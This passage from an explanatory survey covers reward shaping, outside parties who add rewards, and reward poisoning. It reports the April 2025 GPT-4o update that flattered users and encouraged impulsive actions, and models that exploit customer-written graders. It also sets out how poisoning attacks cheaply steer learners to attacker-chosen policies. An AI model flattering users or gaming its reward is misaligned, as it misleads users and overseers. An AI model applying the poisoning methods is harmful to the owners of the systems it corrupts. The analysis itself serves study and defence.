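Revision helped most in tasks with clear stages, such as picking up a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any shaping. Extra training does not explain the gains, because an unshaped DoorKey-8×8 agent trained for as many episodes as the whole revision process used succeeded only 4.7% of the time. On that task, the choice of reward program affected success far more than chance differences between training runs. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.3 percentage points when ten agents trained on the same program, compared with 47.5 when each agent had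 a different program.

It is less clear that the diagnoses themselves caused the improvement. The prompts for revision also included a general list of common faults, which the prompt for writing F once did not. Wang and colleagues separated these influences by giving the model different information during revision:

| Information for the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
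| Scores and list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list clearly helped in KeyCorridor. The specific warnings may have helped in both tasks, but ten runs were too few to establish it.

In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave the model the list and a full description of the environment from the start. Across three language models and the two tasks, revision raised average success in five of the six cases. With Claude Opus 5, KeyCorridor success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, but with Haiku it fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler method did about as well as diagnosis. It generated two programs, revised the better one twice using only its scores, and kept the best of the four. The study therefore supports testing several versions of F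 and warning the model about known faults, but gives only weak support for automated diagnosis.

### Restricting the model to a potential

The rewards in that study had no guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. Letting the model supply only a potential would provide one.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does this for simulated robot arms that open doors and windows, press buttons and operate kitchen equipment. During training, the system shows a small vision-language model pairs of images from the robot's recent experience and asks which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score r for each image from these answers, using the formula

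P(image 1 is closer) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The potential is the score mapped to a value between 0 and 1, then multiplied by 0.9. As the robot reaches new situations, the system collects more comparisons, retrains the network and recalculates the shaping rewards in its stored experience.

On test images from seven tasks, the vision-language models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the images. Even so, averaged over five runs, robots trained with these potentials learned faster than robots trained without shaping in all five tasks where the model beat chance, and slightly faster in the two where it did not.

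For comparison, the researchers also added the network's score directly to the task reward. This worked about as well as the potential in two tasks but interfered with learning in three others.

They then replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and for each rate they trained 20 robots to open a door. Learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, the robots learned more slowly at first than those without shaping. Even when every answer was wrong, they eventually learned the task and did better than the unshaped robots. The researchers suggest that bad guidance may still have made the robots explore more. This is good evidence that a potential limits the damage from bad guidance, at least in tasks where ordinary exploration can find the goal.

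Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a system in which a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores how close the agent is to completing the current one. This score serves as the potential. They checked the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged by calculation on a three-state problem, and it held with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward.

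Their training experiment is only a pilot, and they set the shaping reward to zero. Computing the potential would have required about two language model calls per step, which would have taken weeks on their hardware. Over three runs on a smaller DoorKey task, agents with language-model subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. The agents never advanced past the first subgoal because the model's wording did not match the phrases that the completion checker recognized. The experiment therefore does not show whether the proposed shaping would help.

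The guarantee also appears to fail when the subgoal changes. The published algorithm then computes the credit for entering a state from the old subgoal, but the debit for leaving it from the new one. Suppose a state scores 1 for the subgoal the agent has just completed and 0.1 for the next. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 on entering the state and loses 0.1 one step later, which is 0.09 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.81. This is in effect a bonus for completing subgoals, which could favour one policy over another. The three-state check could not reveal this because its subgoal never changes. Scoring each new state against the new subgoal on arrival would make the credit and debit match.

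### Holding R out as the test

Whether a person, an optimiser or a language model revises F, the main safeguard is to judge each revision by R alone. The trial also has to be long enough. When Wang and colleagues shortened the trial of each new reward from 500 to 300 episodes, one of three DoorKey-8×8 runs ended with an agent that never succeeded, while all three runs had worked with the longer trial.

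The same researchers found that the loop can do harm when it uses the wrong measure of success. They applied their diagnostic rules to simulated running and hopping, which have no finishing point, so the environment never records a success. The combination of high rewards and a zero success rate triggered a reward hacking warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In the hopping task, the resulting agents had an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained without shaping for the same number of episodes. A new rule based on trends in the return stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve performance.

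Results for the image-editing system in the Qwen app depend heavily on the choice of measure. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate suitable suggestions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second version, rewarding suggestions that users were likely to click, along with format, length, variety and similarity to the first model's writing. A third version, trained from the same starting model, added a reward for suggestions that made sense for the current image. For example, "remove the hat" makes no sense for an image without a hat. The last three columns show changes relative to a model that received instructions but no further training, measured in a 14-day test with millions of users.

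| Version | Inconsistent suggestions | Click rate | Edited images kept | Turns per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.0% | +25.3% | +13.7% | +33.6% |
| With click-based reward | 3.7% | +33.5% | +7.5% | +32.6% |
| With consistency reward added | 0.9% | +32.7% | +16.3% | +39.9% |

The researchers measured inconsistency with a model from a different company, so the model that supplied the consistency reward did not grade its own results. Experts also reviewed a sample of the suggestions to check those measurements.

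The second version had the highest click rate of the three, but it also produced the most inconsistent suggestions, and its users kept the fewest edited images. If the designers had judged by click rate alone, they would have kept the wrong F. Holding R out protects the task only if R measures what the designer wants from the task.

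## Outside parties with aims of their own

Whoever supplies F may not care whether the agent does the task. Bignold and colleagues assume that an outside source wants to help the agent reach its goal faster. But the company behind a navigation app, which drivers use to find the fastest route, may also want them to pass businesses that have paid for advertising, as Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues point out in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024). The company can't control which route drivers take, but it can try to influence them by offering a coupon.

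Economists use "principal" to mean the party that pays an agent, and have studied dealings between the two since the 1970s. Most of this work is about principals who can't see what the agent does. The principals in the models below can see the agent's behaviour and add to its reward, but can't choose its actions.

### Paying for a different policy

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes an agent with reward R and an interested party with a different reward, G. The party adds a shaping reward F to some states, which serves its own aims instead of the task, and the agent then follows the best policy under R + F. The party wants to maximize its return under G, but it can't punish the agent or offer more than a set amount in any one state. The expected discounted total of F that the agent collects must also stay within a limit.

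Suppose the two-step corridor has an added side room, C. From B, the agent can also step into C for a task reward of 0. From C, it can step to G for a reward of 1 or back to B for 0. Going through C takes an extra step, which lowers the task return from 0.9 to 0.81. A principal earns 0.5 each time the agent enters C, as a shop might earn from a visitor, and offers the agent a bonus for entering. All values in the table are discounted totals starting from A.

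| Bonus for entering C | Agent's best policy | Task return | Return with bonus | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight to G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.11 | One visit to C, then G | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 0.22 | Back and forth between B and C forever | 0 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

The detour lowers the agent's return at B by 0.1, so the agent takes it for any larger bonus. If the bonus is above 0.211, the same threshold as for the plain bonus in the original corridor, the agent stops going to G at all. The principal has no objection to the task, but it earns almost four times as much if the agent never finishes.

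If the bonus is never negative, an agent that finds its best policy gives up no more task return than the bonus it collects, because otherwise it would do better to ignore the bonus and take the best route for the task. A driver who accepts a coupon is therefore no worse off, since the coupon at least makes up for the delay. For a trained program, however, the bonus is only a number in a training run. The owner of the task receives none of it and gets an agent with a task return of 0.81 instead of 0.9. To break even, the owner would need a separate payment from the principal.

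### What a budget can buy

If the principal knows R, finding incentives that induce a chosen policy is fairly easy, but choosing the policy is hard. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) finds the incentives with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose each episode starts in one of three corridors, chosen at random, and each corridor has its own side room. The principal can offer bonuses that add up to at most 1.0. Getting the agent to detour into the first room takes a bonus of 0.6 and is worth 0.8 to the principal. The other two detours take 0.5 each and are worth 0.5 each. The first gives the most value per unit of bonus, but it leaves too little for another. The principal does better to choose the other two, which are worth 1.0 together. Checking every combination is easy with three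 rooms, but the number of combinations doubles with each room added.

This is the knapsack problem. Zhang and Parkes use it to prove that the principal's problem is NP-hard, as do Ben-Porat and colleagues. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The two papers define the budget differently. Zhang and Parkes limit what the agent is expected to collect, while Ben-Porat and colleagues limit the sum of the bonuses on offer, however often the agent collects them. The difference matters when the agent can repeat a step. For example, a bonus of 0.22 for entering C uses 0.22 of Ben-Porat and colleagues' budget, but an agent that keeps returning to C collects a discounted total of 1.04. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that every episode has a fixed number of steps, which limits this excess, and they say their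 methods can also handle a limit on actual payments.

In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the principal has a budget of 1. The agent's favourite route gives the agent 8 and the principal 2. The principal would prefer a route that gives it 5 and the agent 6, but the agent would need a bonus of 2 to take it. The budget is enough for a route that gives the principal 3.5 and the agent 7. With the bonus, the agent again gets 8, and the paper assumes that the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour. If the agent's own reward were someone's task reward, that person would lose 1 so that the principal could gain 1.5.

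Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient methods for two types of task. In the first, the states form a tree, so each state can be reached directly from only one other, although chance can affect which branch the agent takes. Their STAR algorithm gets the principal at least the best return possible within the budget, provided the principal may exceed that budget by a small percentage. Tasks of the second type involve no chance and last a fixed number of steps, H. For these, the DFAR algorithm finds the exact best offer if all rewards are multiples of some unit ε. For other rewards, it comes within Hε of the best return while exceeding the budget by at most Hε.

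The NP-hardness of finding the best offer gives the owner of a task little protection, because a principal can benefit from an offer that isn't the best. For small tasks, the principal may also be able to find the best one.

### When the principal doesn't know what the agent wants

A principal often doesn't know the agent's reward, and watching the agent doesn't fully reveal it. An agent walks straight to G whether the goal is worth 1 or 10. The detour through C lowers the agent's return by 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the principal can't tell how much to offer.

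Zhang and Parkes solve this by experiment. The principal guesses a reward that fits the agent's behaviour so far, makes the offer that would be best if the guess were right, and observes the agent's response. If the agent ignores a bonus of 0.5 for entering C, for example, the goal must be worth at least 5 to it, so the principal can rule out every lower value. The principal also records the most successful offer so far, and stops when no remaining guess could lead to a significantly better one. Zhang and Parkes proved that the number of rounds is limited, and in tests with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the method needed very few.

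They chose this approach partly because a principal that can't control the agent probably can't make it answer questions either. But they assumed the agent treats each offer as if it were the last. An agent that thought ahead might turn down 0.5 in the hope of a higher offer.

### Ruling out actions

Some outside parties want to prevent a particular action and don't mind what the agent does instead. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who knows that certain actions are unsafe in certain states. The designer changes the reward so that every near-optimal policy under the new reward avoids those actions, while trying to keep the change small and the agent's score on the original reward high. A weight λ sets how much that score matters compared with the size of the change.

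They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. Suppose a safety officer forbids the direct step from B to G because it crosses a driveway. The route through C is worth 0.1 less, so the officer has to close this gap and add a small margin. Adding 0.1 to the reward for entering C closes the gap with a change of size 0.1. Adding 0.05 there and subtracting 0.05 from the direct step also closes it, with a change of size only about 0.07.

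Forbidding actions is harder than forcing a particular policy, because there may be an enormous number of acceptable policies and the designer has to find one that can be promoted with a small change to the reward. Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding even a roughly optimal change is NP-hard, except in tasks where actions don't affect what happens next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. For other tasks, Banihashem and colleagues search for a good acceptable policy and change the reward to force it.

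The safety officer and the shopkeeper each send the agent through C and reduce the task return by 0.09, so we can't tell from R alone that one of them had a good reason.

### Agents that pay one another

The principal can also be another learning agent. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) have each agent learn a second function that sets how much reward it gives the others for their actions. Each agent learns its ordinary policy from its own task reward plus whatever reward the others give it.

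One of their test games has two agents and a locked door. An agent that goes through the door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1. If the agents can't give each other rewards, neither gains by pulling the lever, and agents that learn only from their own rewards never get a positive score. If one agent gives the other 2 for pulling the lever, the first ends up with 8 and the second with 1.

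According to Yang and colleagues, adding "pay the other agent" to an agent's list of actions doesn't work well. A payment changes the other agent's behaviour only after many updates, usually over several episodes, whereas an ordinary learner looks for benefits within one episode. In their method, the payer waits until the others have learned from its payments, observes how they now behave, and adjusts the payments to increase its own task reward minus the cost of the payments. This requires it to know or estimate how the others learn.

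Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In a larger game called Cleanup, agents found a nearly ideal way to divide the work. Payment can make everyone better off in both games, but the payer learns only to increase its own reward, so the same method could lead it to pay another agent to take a detour. Even in the door game, the agent at the lever has a task return of −1, and its owner gains only if the payment is worth something outside the game.

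### Users' ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, attributes this partly to a change in the reward.

OpenAI trains such updates on several rewards at once. These rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes related to memory and more recent data.

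OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Changes that look harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.3 less than a frank one, and each of two changes adds 0.2 in favour of the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both.

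The users rated individual answers and were not trying to change the model's character. OpenAI decided to turn those ratings into a reward and chose how much weight to give it.

OpenAI had tested the model in several ways before the release:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
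| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy before release | None |

The user trial could not serve as an independent check because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. An update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not it has become sycophantic. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. The experts' unease was the only warning. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

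OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release even if the numbers look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

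OpenAI inferred its explanation for the sycophancy, which it calls an "early assessment". Its account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, and it doesn't give the reward weights. OpenAI says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The account is good evidence that the tests failed to prevent the release of a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that users' ratings were the main cause of the sycophancy.

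Alibaba's test of editing suggestions in its Qwen app gives more direct evidence that users' immediate reactions can mislead. With a click-based reward, users clicked more often but kept fewer of the edited images. But several other rewards changed at the same time, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the click-based reward either.

### Customers who write the reward

Some companies let customers supply the reward for training a model. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes one such service, in which the customer writes a grader, a program that scores every answer the model gives during training. The guide describes no other source of reward, so the grader replaces the task reward rather than adding a shaping reward to it.

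According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader can check for an exact string, measure similarity to a reference answer, ask another language model for a score, or run the customer's own Python code. The customer can combine several scores with a formula. In the guide's main example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of its score comes from choosing the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half from another model's rating of its explanation.

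OpenAI keeps control of the rest. It offers only one base model for this kind of training, o4-mini, and runs the training algorithm itself. It decides which models can act as graders and doesn't let the customer's code access the network. It screens the training data, and after training it tests the model in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and help with illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI doesn't allow the model to be deployed.

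OpenAI therefore keeps its own requirements out of the training reward and tests for them at the end. This prevents customers from outweighing the requirements with a large reward for something else, but the test covers only 13 categories. For example, a retailer might give its shopping assistant extra reward for recommending the retailer's own brand. No category specifically covers commercial bias, although one covers advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. The retailer would be satisfied with the result, but its shoppers would be worse served.

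Customers can also harm themselves with a poor grader. OpenAI keeps the three versions of the model that score highest on a validation set, but those scores also come from the customer's grader. A model that has learned to exploit the grader will therefore look like one of the best. OpenAI warns customers about this and advises them to compare the grader's scores with human experts' judgements.

OpenAI is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used its fine-tuning platform lost access to training on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026, which would leave no model for this kind of training unless it adds another.

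Other providers offer similar services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) announced a service for the Nova 2 Lite model. In AWS's documentation, *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes how customers can write their own reward code or use a language model as a judge, and *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes custom reward code for models with published parameters. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview. Microsoft also required customers to define a grader.

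### Limits on an outside party

A task's owner can restrict the rewards an outside party may add, test the trained agent, or require the party to disclose what it added. The table compares these options for the corridor with the side room, assuming that the party profits from visits to C and that the agent eventually learns its best policy.

| Limit | One visit to C | Endless visits to C | Slower learning |
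|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of at most 0.15 per step | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| At most 0.5 collected in total, with discounting | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| Potential-based shaping only | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Test of the final agent under R | Detected if the test counts steps | Detected | Detected if it lasts to the end of training |
| Published record of the added rewards | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

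A cap on each step's bonus is easy to enforce, but the right cap depends on the task. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of only 0.01 is enough to induce a single visit, and a bonus above 0.020 makes endless visits the best policy, so a cap of 0.15 prevents neither. The general bound on the loss from a capped F is usually too loose to help the owner choose a better cap. A cap may also have little effect if the training algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does.

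Limiting the total bonus that the agent collects gives the owner a clearer guarantee. If the bonus is never negative and the agent finds its best policy, the task return falls by no more than the limit. A limit of 0.05 would rule out the visit to C, because the agent would have to collect at least 0.09. To enforce the limit, someone has to track what the agent collects, not just what the party offers.

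Neither restriction prevents the party from deciding between policies that have the same task return. If R counted only whether the agent reached G, without discounting, going through C would not reduce the task return, and the smallest bonus would be enough to make the agent do it. In general, an outside party needs only a very small bonus to influence any behavior that R doesn't measure.

If the party may supply only potentials, it can't make the detour optimal, however large the potentials are, because the agent loses the reward for entering C when it leaves. But the party can still slow learning. If it sets the potentials of A and B to 100 and leaves the others at zero, stepping from B to G gives 1 − 100 = −99. A Q-learner in the original corridor that starts with all its estimates at zero, has a learning rate of 1 and doesn't explore randomly will then step into G once and turn back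 at B 22 times before it steps forward again. It turns back 44 times if the potentials are 10,000, and 230 times if they are 100 and γ = 0.99.

The owner can reduce this delay by limiting the size of the potentials and how often the party may change them. A party that could keep raising them might repeat the delay until training ended. Potentials can also influence which of several equally good policies the agent learns. Even if the final policy is unaffected, the party may profit from what the agent does during training. For example, a shop near a robot's training ground would benefit each time the robot visited it while exploring.

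Testing the trained agent under R can guard against any kind of F, but only if the test is sensitive enough. A test that records only whether the agent reaches G would give both the direct route and the detour a score of 100%. Small losses are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a bonus lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 89%, the owner would need to test each version about 7,500 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had many tests, but none for sycophancy.

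In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues propose that developers publish a record of what a system learns from. In a Reward Report, designers list the kinds of feedback the system uses and the performance measures they considered. They also explain why they chose the system's states, actions and rewards, and state when they will have to update the report after seeing how the system behaves. Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs such documents because many of its risks come from how designers define the task, and checking outputs afterwards may come too late. They want outside auditors to be able to check the reports and people to be able to challenge them in court. They recommend making the reports part of the oversight of safety-critical systems.

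A report of this kind doesn't change what the agent learns, so it helps only if a reader recognizes the problem and has the power to act on it. A list of rewards may not show how strongly each one influences training. A truthful entry for the GPT-4o update would have listed a new reward based on users' ratings. Many readers would have approved, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. To see the danger, they would also have needed to know how the new reward affected the influence of the primary one, and that nobody had tested the model for sycophancy.

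## Deliberate corruption of the reward

In reward poisoning, an attacker alters a learner's rewards to make it learn a policy the attacker has chosen, called the target policy. The learner still trains on R + F, but the attacker supplies F. A company that offers drivers a coupon also adds to their reward to change their policy, but the drivers know about the coupon and can turn it down. A poisoned learner cannot separate F from R, and its owner has not agreed to F.

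Researchers usually assume that the attacker wants to keep changes to the reward small, because each change uses resources or makes detection more likely.

### Why poisoning can be cheap

An attacker who wants the agent in the two-step corridor to circle between A and B forever can add a bonus of more than 0.211 to each move from A to B. The agent collects this bonus on every circuit, so the attacker has to keep adding it for as long as training lasts.

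The attacker could instead subtract slightly more than 1 from the reward for entering the goal G. Entering G is then worth slightly less than 0, while circling is worth exactly 0, so circling is the best policy. The attacker alters the reward only when the learner enters G.

The total cost depends on how often the learner keeps trying the goal. Suppose it tries the goal with probability 1/n on its nth visit to B. The table compares three attacks. Size is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the middle row shows roughly the smallest change that makes circling the best policy.

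| Change to the rewards | Size | Total paid in 10,000 steps | Total paid in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B: +0.22 | 0.22 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| A to B: +0.093; B to A: +0.103; B to G: −0.020 | 0.14 | 980 | 9,800 |
| B to G: −1.01 | 1.01 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

The penalty is the largest change to the reward, but maintaining it takes by far the least further change. Training for ten times as long raises the total change by only a quarter, because the learner stops trying to reach the goal. If it always tried the goal on 5% of its visits to B, the attacker would have to change the reward by a total of about 250 in 10,000 steps and 2,500 in 100,000.

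### Attackers who watch the learner

Some early research studied attackers who edit a stored set of rewards before training. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ while a Q-learner trains.

They proved that the learner's estimates end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct values. At B in the corridor, the correct values of stepping forward and stepping back differ by 0.19. The attacker can lower one and raise the other, so it cannot reverse their order in the long run if

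2Δ/(1 − γ) < 0.19

With γ = 0.9, every attack with Δ below 0.0095 eventually fails. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some attack succeeds if Δ is above 0.19 × (1 + γ)/2, or about 0.18. Their theorems don't settle whether an attack can succeed between these values. In the corridor, changing all three rewards by 0.091, which is within this range, is enough for an attack to succeed.

A fixed attack changes a given step's reward in the same way every time, while the change in an adaptive attack also depends on the learner's current estimates. A fixed attack can't succeed until the learner happens to visit the states the attacker is targeting, which can take exponentially longer as the number of states grows. An adaptive attack can first steer the learner to those states, so the time needed grows only polynomially if the attacker targets only a few states and can make large enough changes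 to the reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a row of five states where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The target policy made the agent walk into the wall at the left-hand end. Over 100,000 steps, a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 left the learner's policy different from the target on about 9,430 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 reduced this to about 30. The different limits make this comparison unfair, but when both attacks had a limit of 2, the fixed attack's time still grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attack's grew linearly. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage.

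These figures measure how long an attack takes, not how much reward the attacker changes. They also assume that the attacker can see the learner's estimates.

In 2020, Rakhsha and co-authors studied a different problem, which Banihashem and colleagues describe as finding the smallest change to the reward that forces a target policy. The change is easy to compute because the attacker only needs to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the attacker makes 80 comparisons instead of about 95 trillion. In 2021, Rakhsha and co-authors extended this to attackers who know neither the learner nor the environment.

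### A test for whether an attack can stay cheap

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong et al., ICML 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can induce a target policy with only a small total change to the rewards. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ, where the weights θ can differ between steps of an episode. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case where each action in each state has its own feature.

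The learner trains for T episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. The attacker knows the environment completely, sees each state, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the reward over all steps and episodes.

The attack succeeds if both this cost and the number of episodes in which the learner departs from the target policy grow more slowly than T. If the cost grows like √T, for example, the average cost per episode shrinks towards zero.

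To apply the test, the attacker looks for altered weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible under three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action is worth at least ε more than any other action under the altered reward.
2. The reward for the target policy's own actions in those states stays the same.
3. The altered weights stay within a size limit, ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d.

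The largest possible margin is ε\*. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attacker can induce the target policy at a cost that grows more slowly than T if and only if ε\* is above 0. Finding ε\* means solving a convex quadratic program, which standard software can do efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

The second condition keeps the cost low, because the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the target. Each departure from the target costs the learner at least ε\* in altered reward. The proof assumes a no-regret learner, which is one whose total shortfall from the best policy, called its regret, grows more slowly than T. Therefore

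number of departures ≤ regret/ε\*

The attacker changes the reward by a limited amount for each departure, so the total change also grows more slowly than T. If the regret is √T and ε\* is 0.1, the learner departs from the target at most 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes and at most 10,000 times in a million, so the maximum rate of departure falls from 10% to 1%.

In the corridor, the penalty at the goal meets all three conditions if each step has its own feature. A bonus for circling violates the second condition.

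Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold as a special case of their test, but the corridor example suggests that it is not. With a limit of 0.2 per step, Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack makes circling the best policy, partly by adding reward for circling. The new test does not allow that addition, and a penalty of 0.2 alone leaves the goal worth 0.8, so ε\* is −0.8. The earlier threshold concerns whether an attack can work at all, and the new test whether it can require less corruption over time.

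The paper also presents an attack for someone who has to estimate the environment while attacking. The amount of corruption it needs grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so 16 times as many episodes require at most about 8 times as much corruption. This result depends on further assumptions about the learner and the data. If this attack fails, a different one might still work.

### Why some environments resist

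Suppose a delivery robot can carry one or two parcels on each trip and earns 0.5 per parcel. It models the reward as proportional to the number of parcels, so it only has to learn the value of one parcel. An attacker wants the robot to carry one parcel at a time. If the reward for one parcel stays at 0.5, a proportional reward for two must be 1, so ε\* is −0.5.

The attacker could still report a false reward whenever the robot carries two parcels. But every honest reward for a single parcel is further evidence that two are worth 1, so the robot keeps going back to carrying two. To stop this, the attacker has to falsify rewards on a steady share of trips, so the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T. The robot has no defence against poisoning, but learning from honest rewards also corrects for the false ones.

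Similarly, a reward that depends linearly on speed can favour the slowest or the fastest speed, but it can't make a medium speed better than both.

This protection depends on the learner as well as the environment. If the robot kept separate estimates for one parcel and two, the attacker could subtract slightly more than 0.5 from the reward for two parcels, and would need to do so less and less often as the robot stopped choosing them. This is consistent with the theorem, which defines an environment as resistant if at least one no-regret learner there resists attacks that make only a small total change to the reward.

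The learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear decision processes that favours actions whose value is still uncertain. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe it as the ordinary, undefended version, but their proof changes one setting, which controls how strongly the algorithm pulls its estimated weights towards zero. The original keeps this setting at 1, while theirs increases it during training. They prove that the altered algorithm is still a no-regret learner.

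### Predictions on learned approximations

Few realistic tasks are linear, so the researchers used a program to learn linear approximations of four standard tasks. The learning involves chance, so different runs on the same task produced some approximations rated vulnerable by the test and others rated resistant. The researchers collected 100 of each and attacked a learner in each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

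The target policies made a simulated cheetah run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the target policy avoided the goal. The researchers checked whether the attacker's total change to the reward grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to its early growth, and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of cases in which the prediction was right.

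| Task | Vulnerable: spending slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Resistant: spending did not slow | Resistant: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcomes well, but in Mountain Car the attacker still got the behaviour it wanted in 12% of the cases the test classified as resistant.

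The verdict also applies to the learned approximation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be guaranteed for the original task, although they claim in their conclusion that the test predicts attacks there. The same cheetah task produced both verdicts, so the verdict can't depend on the task alone. To get enough approximations of each type, the researchers stopped the learning program early and tuned its settings by hand, so some of the resistance to attack may come from inaccurate approximations.

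A separate test on artificial environments added noise to the reward weights. When ε\* was more than 0.1 away from zero, the verdict stayed the same at least 98% of the time. When ε\* was closer to zero, that rate fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Even a little noise in the features could often reverse the verdict. This matters more in practice because a program has to learn the features.

### Defences and what they cost

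Zhang and colleagues suggest designing the task so that the best action in each state is much better than the alternatives. Multiplying every reward in the corridor by ten would raise the threshold below which all attacks fail, from 0.0095 to 0.095, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. Potential-based shaping can't provide this protection because it leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so the designer has to change R itself.

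*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defense for an agent that receives a complete but possibly poisoned reward function. The defense assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that gives the attacker's target policy a certain margin over other policies. If an action trails the target by exactly that margin, the attacker may have lowered its reward only as far as necessary. The agent works out which true rewards are consistent with such an attack and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those rewards.

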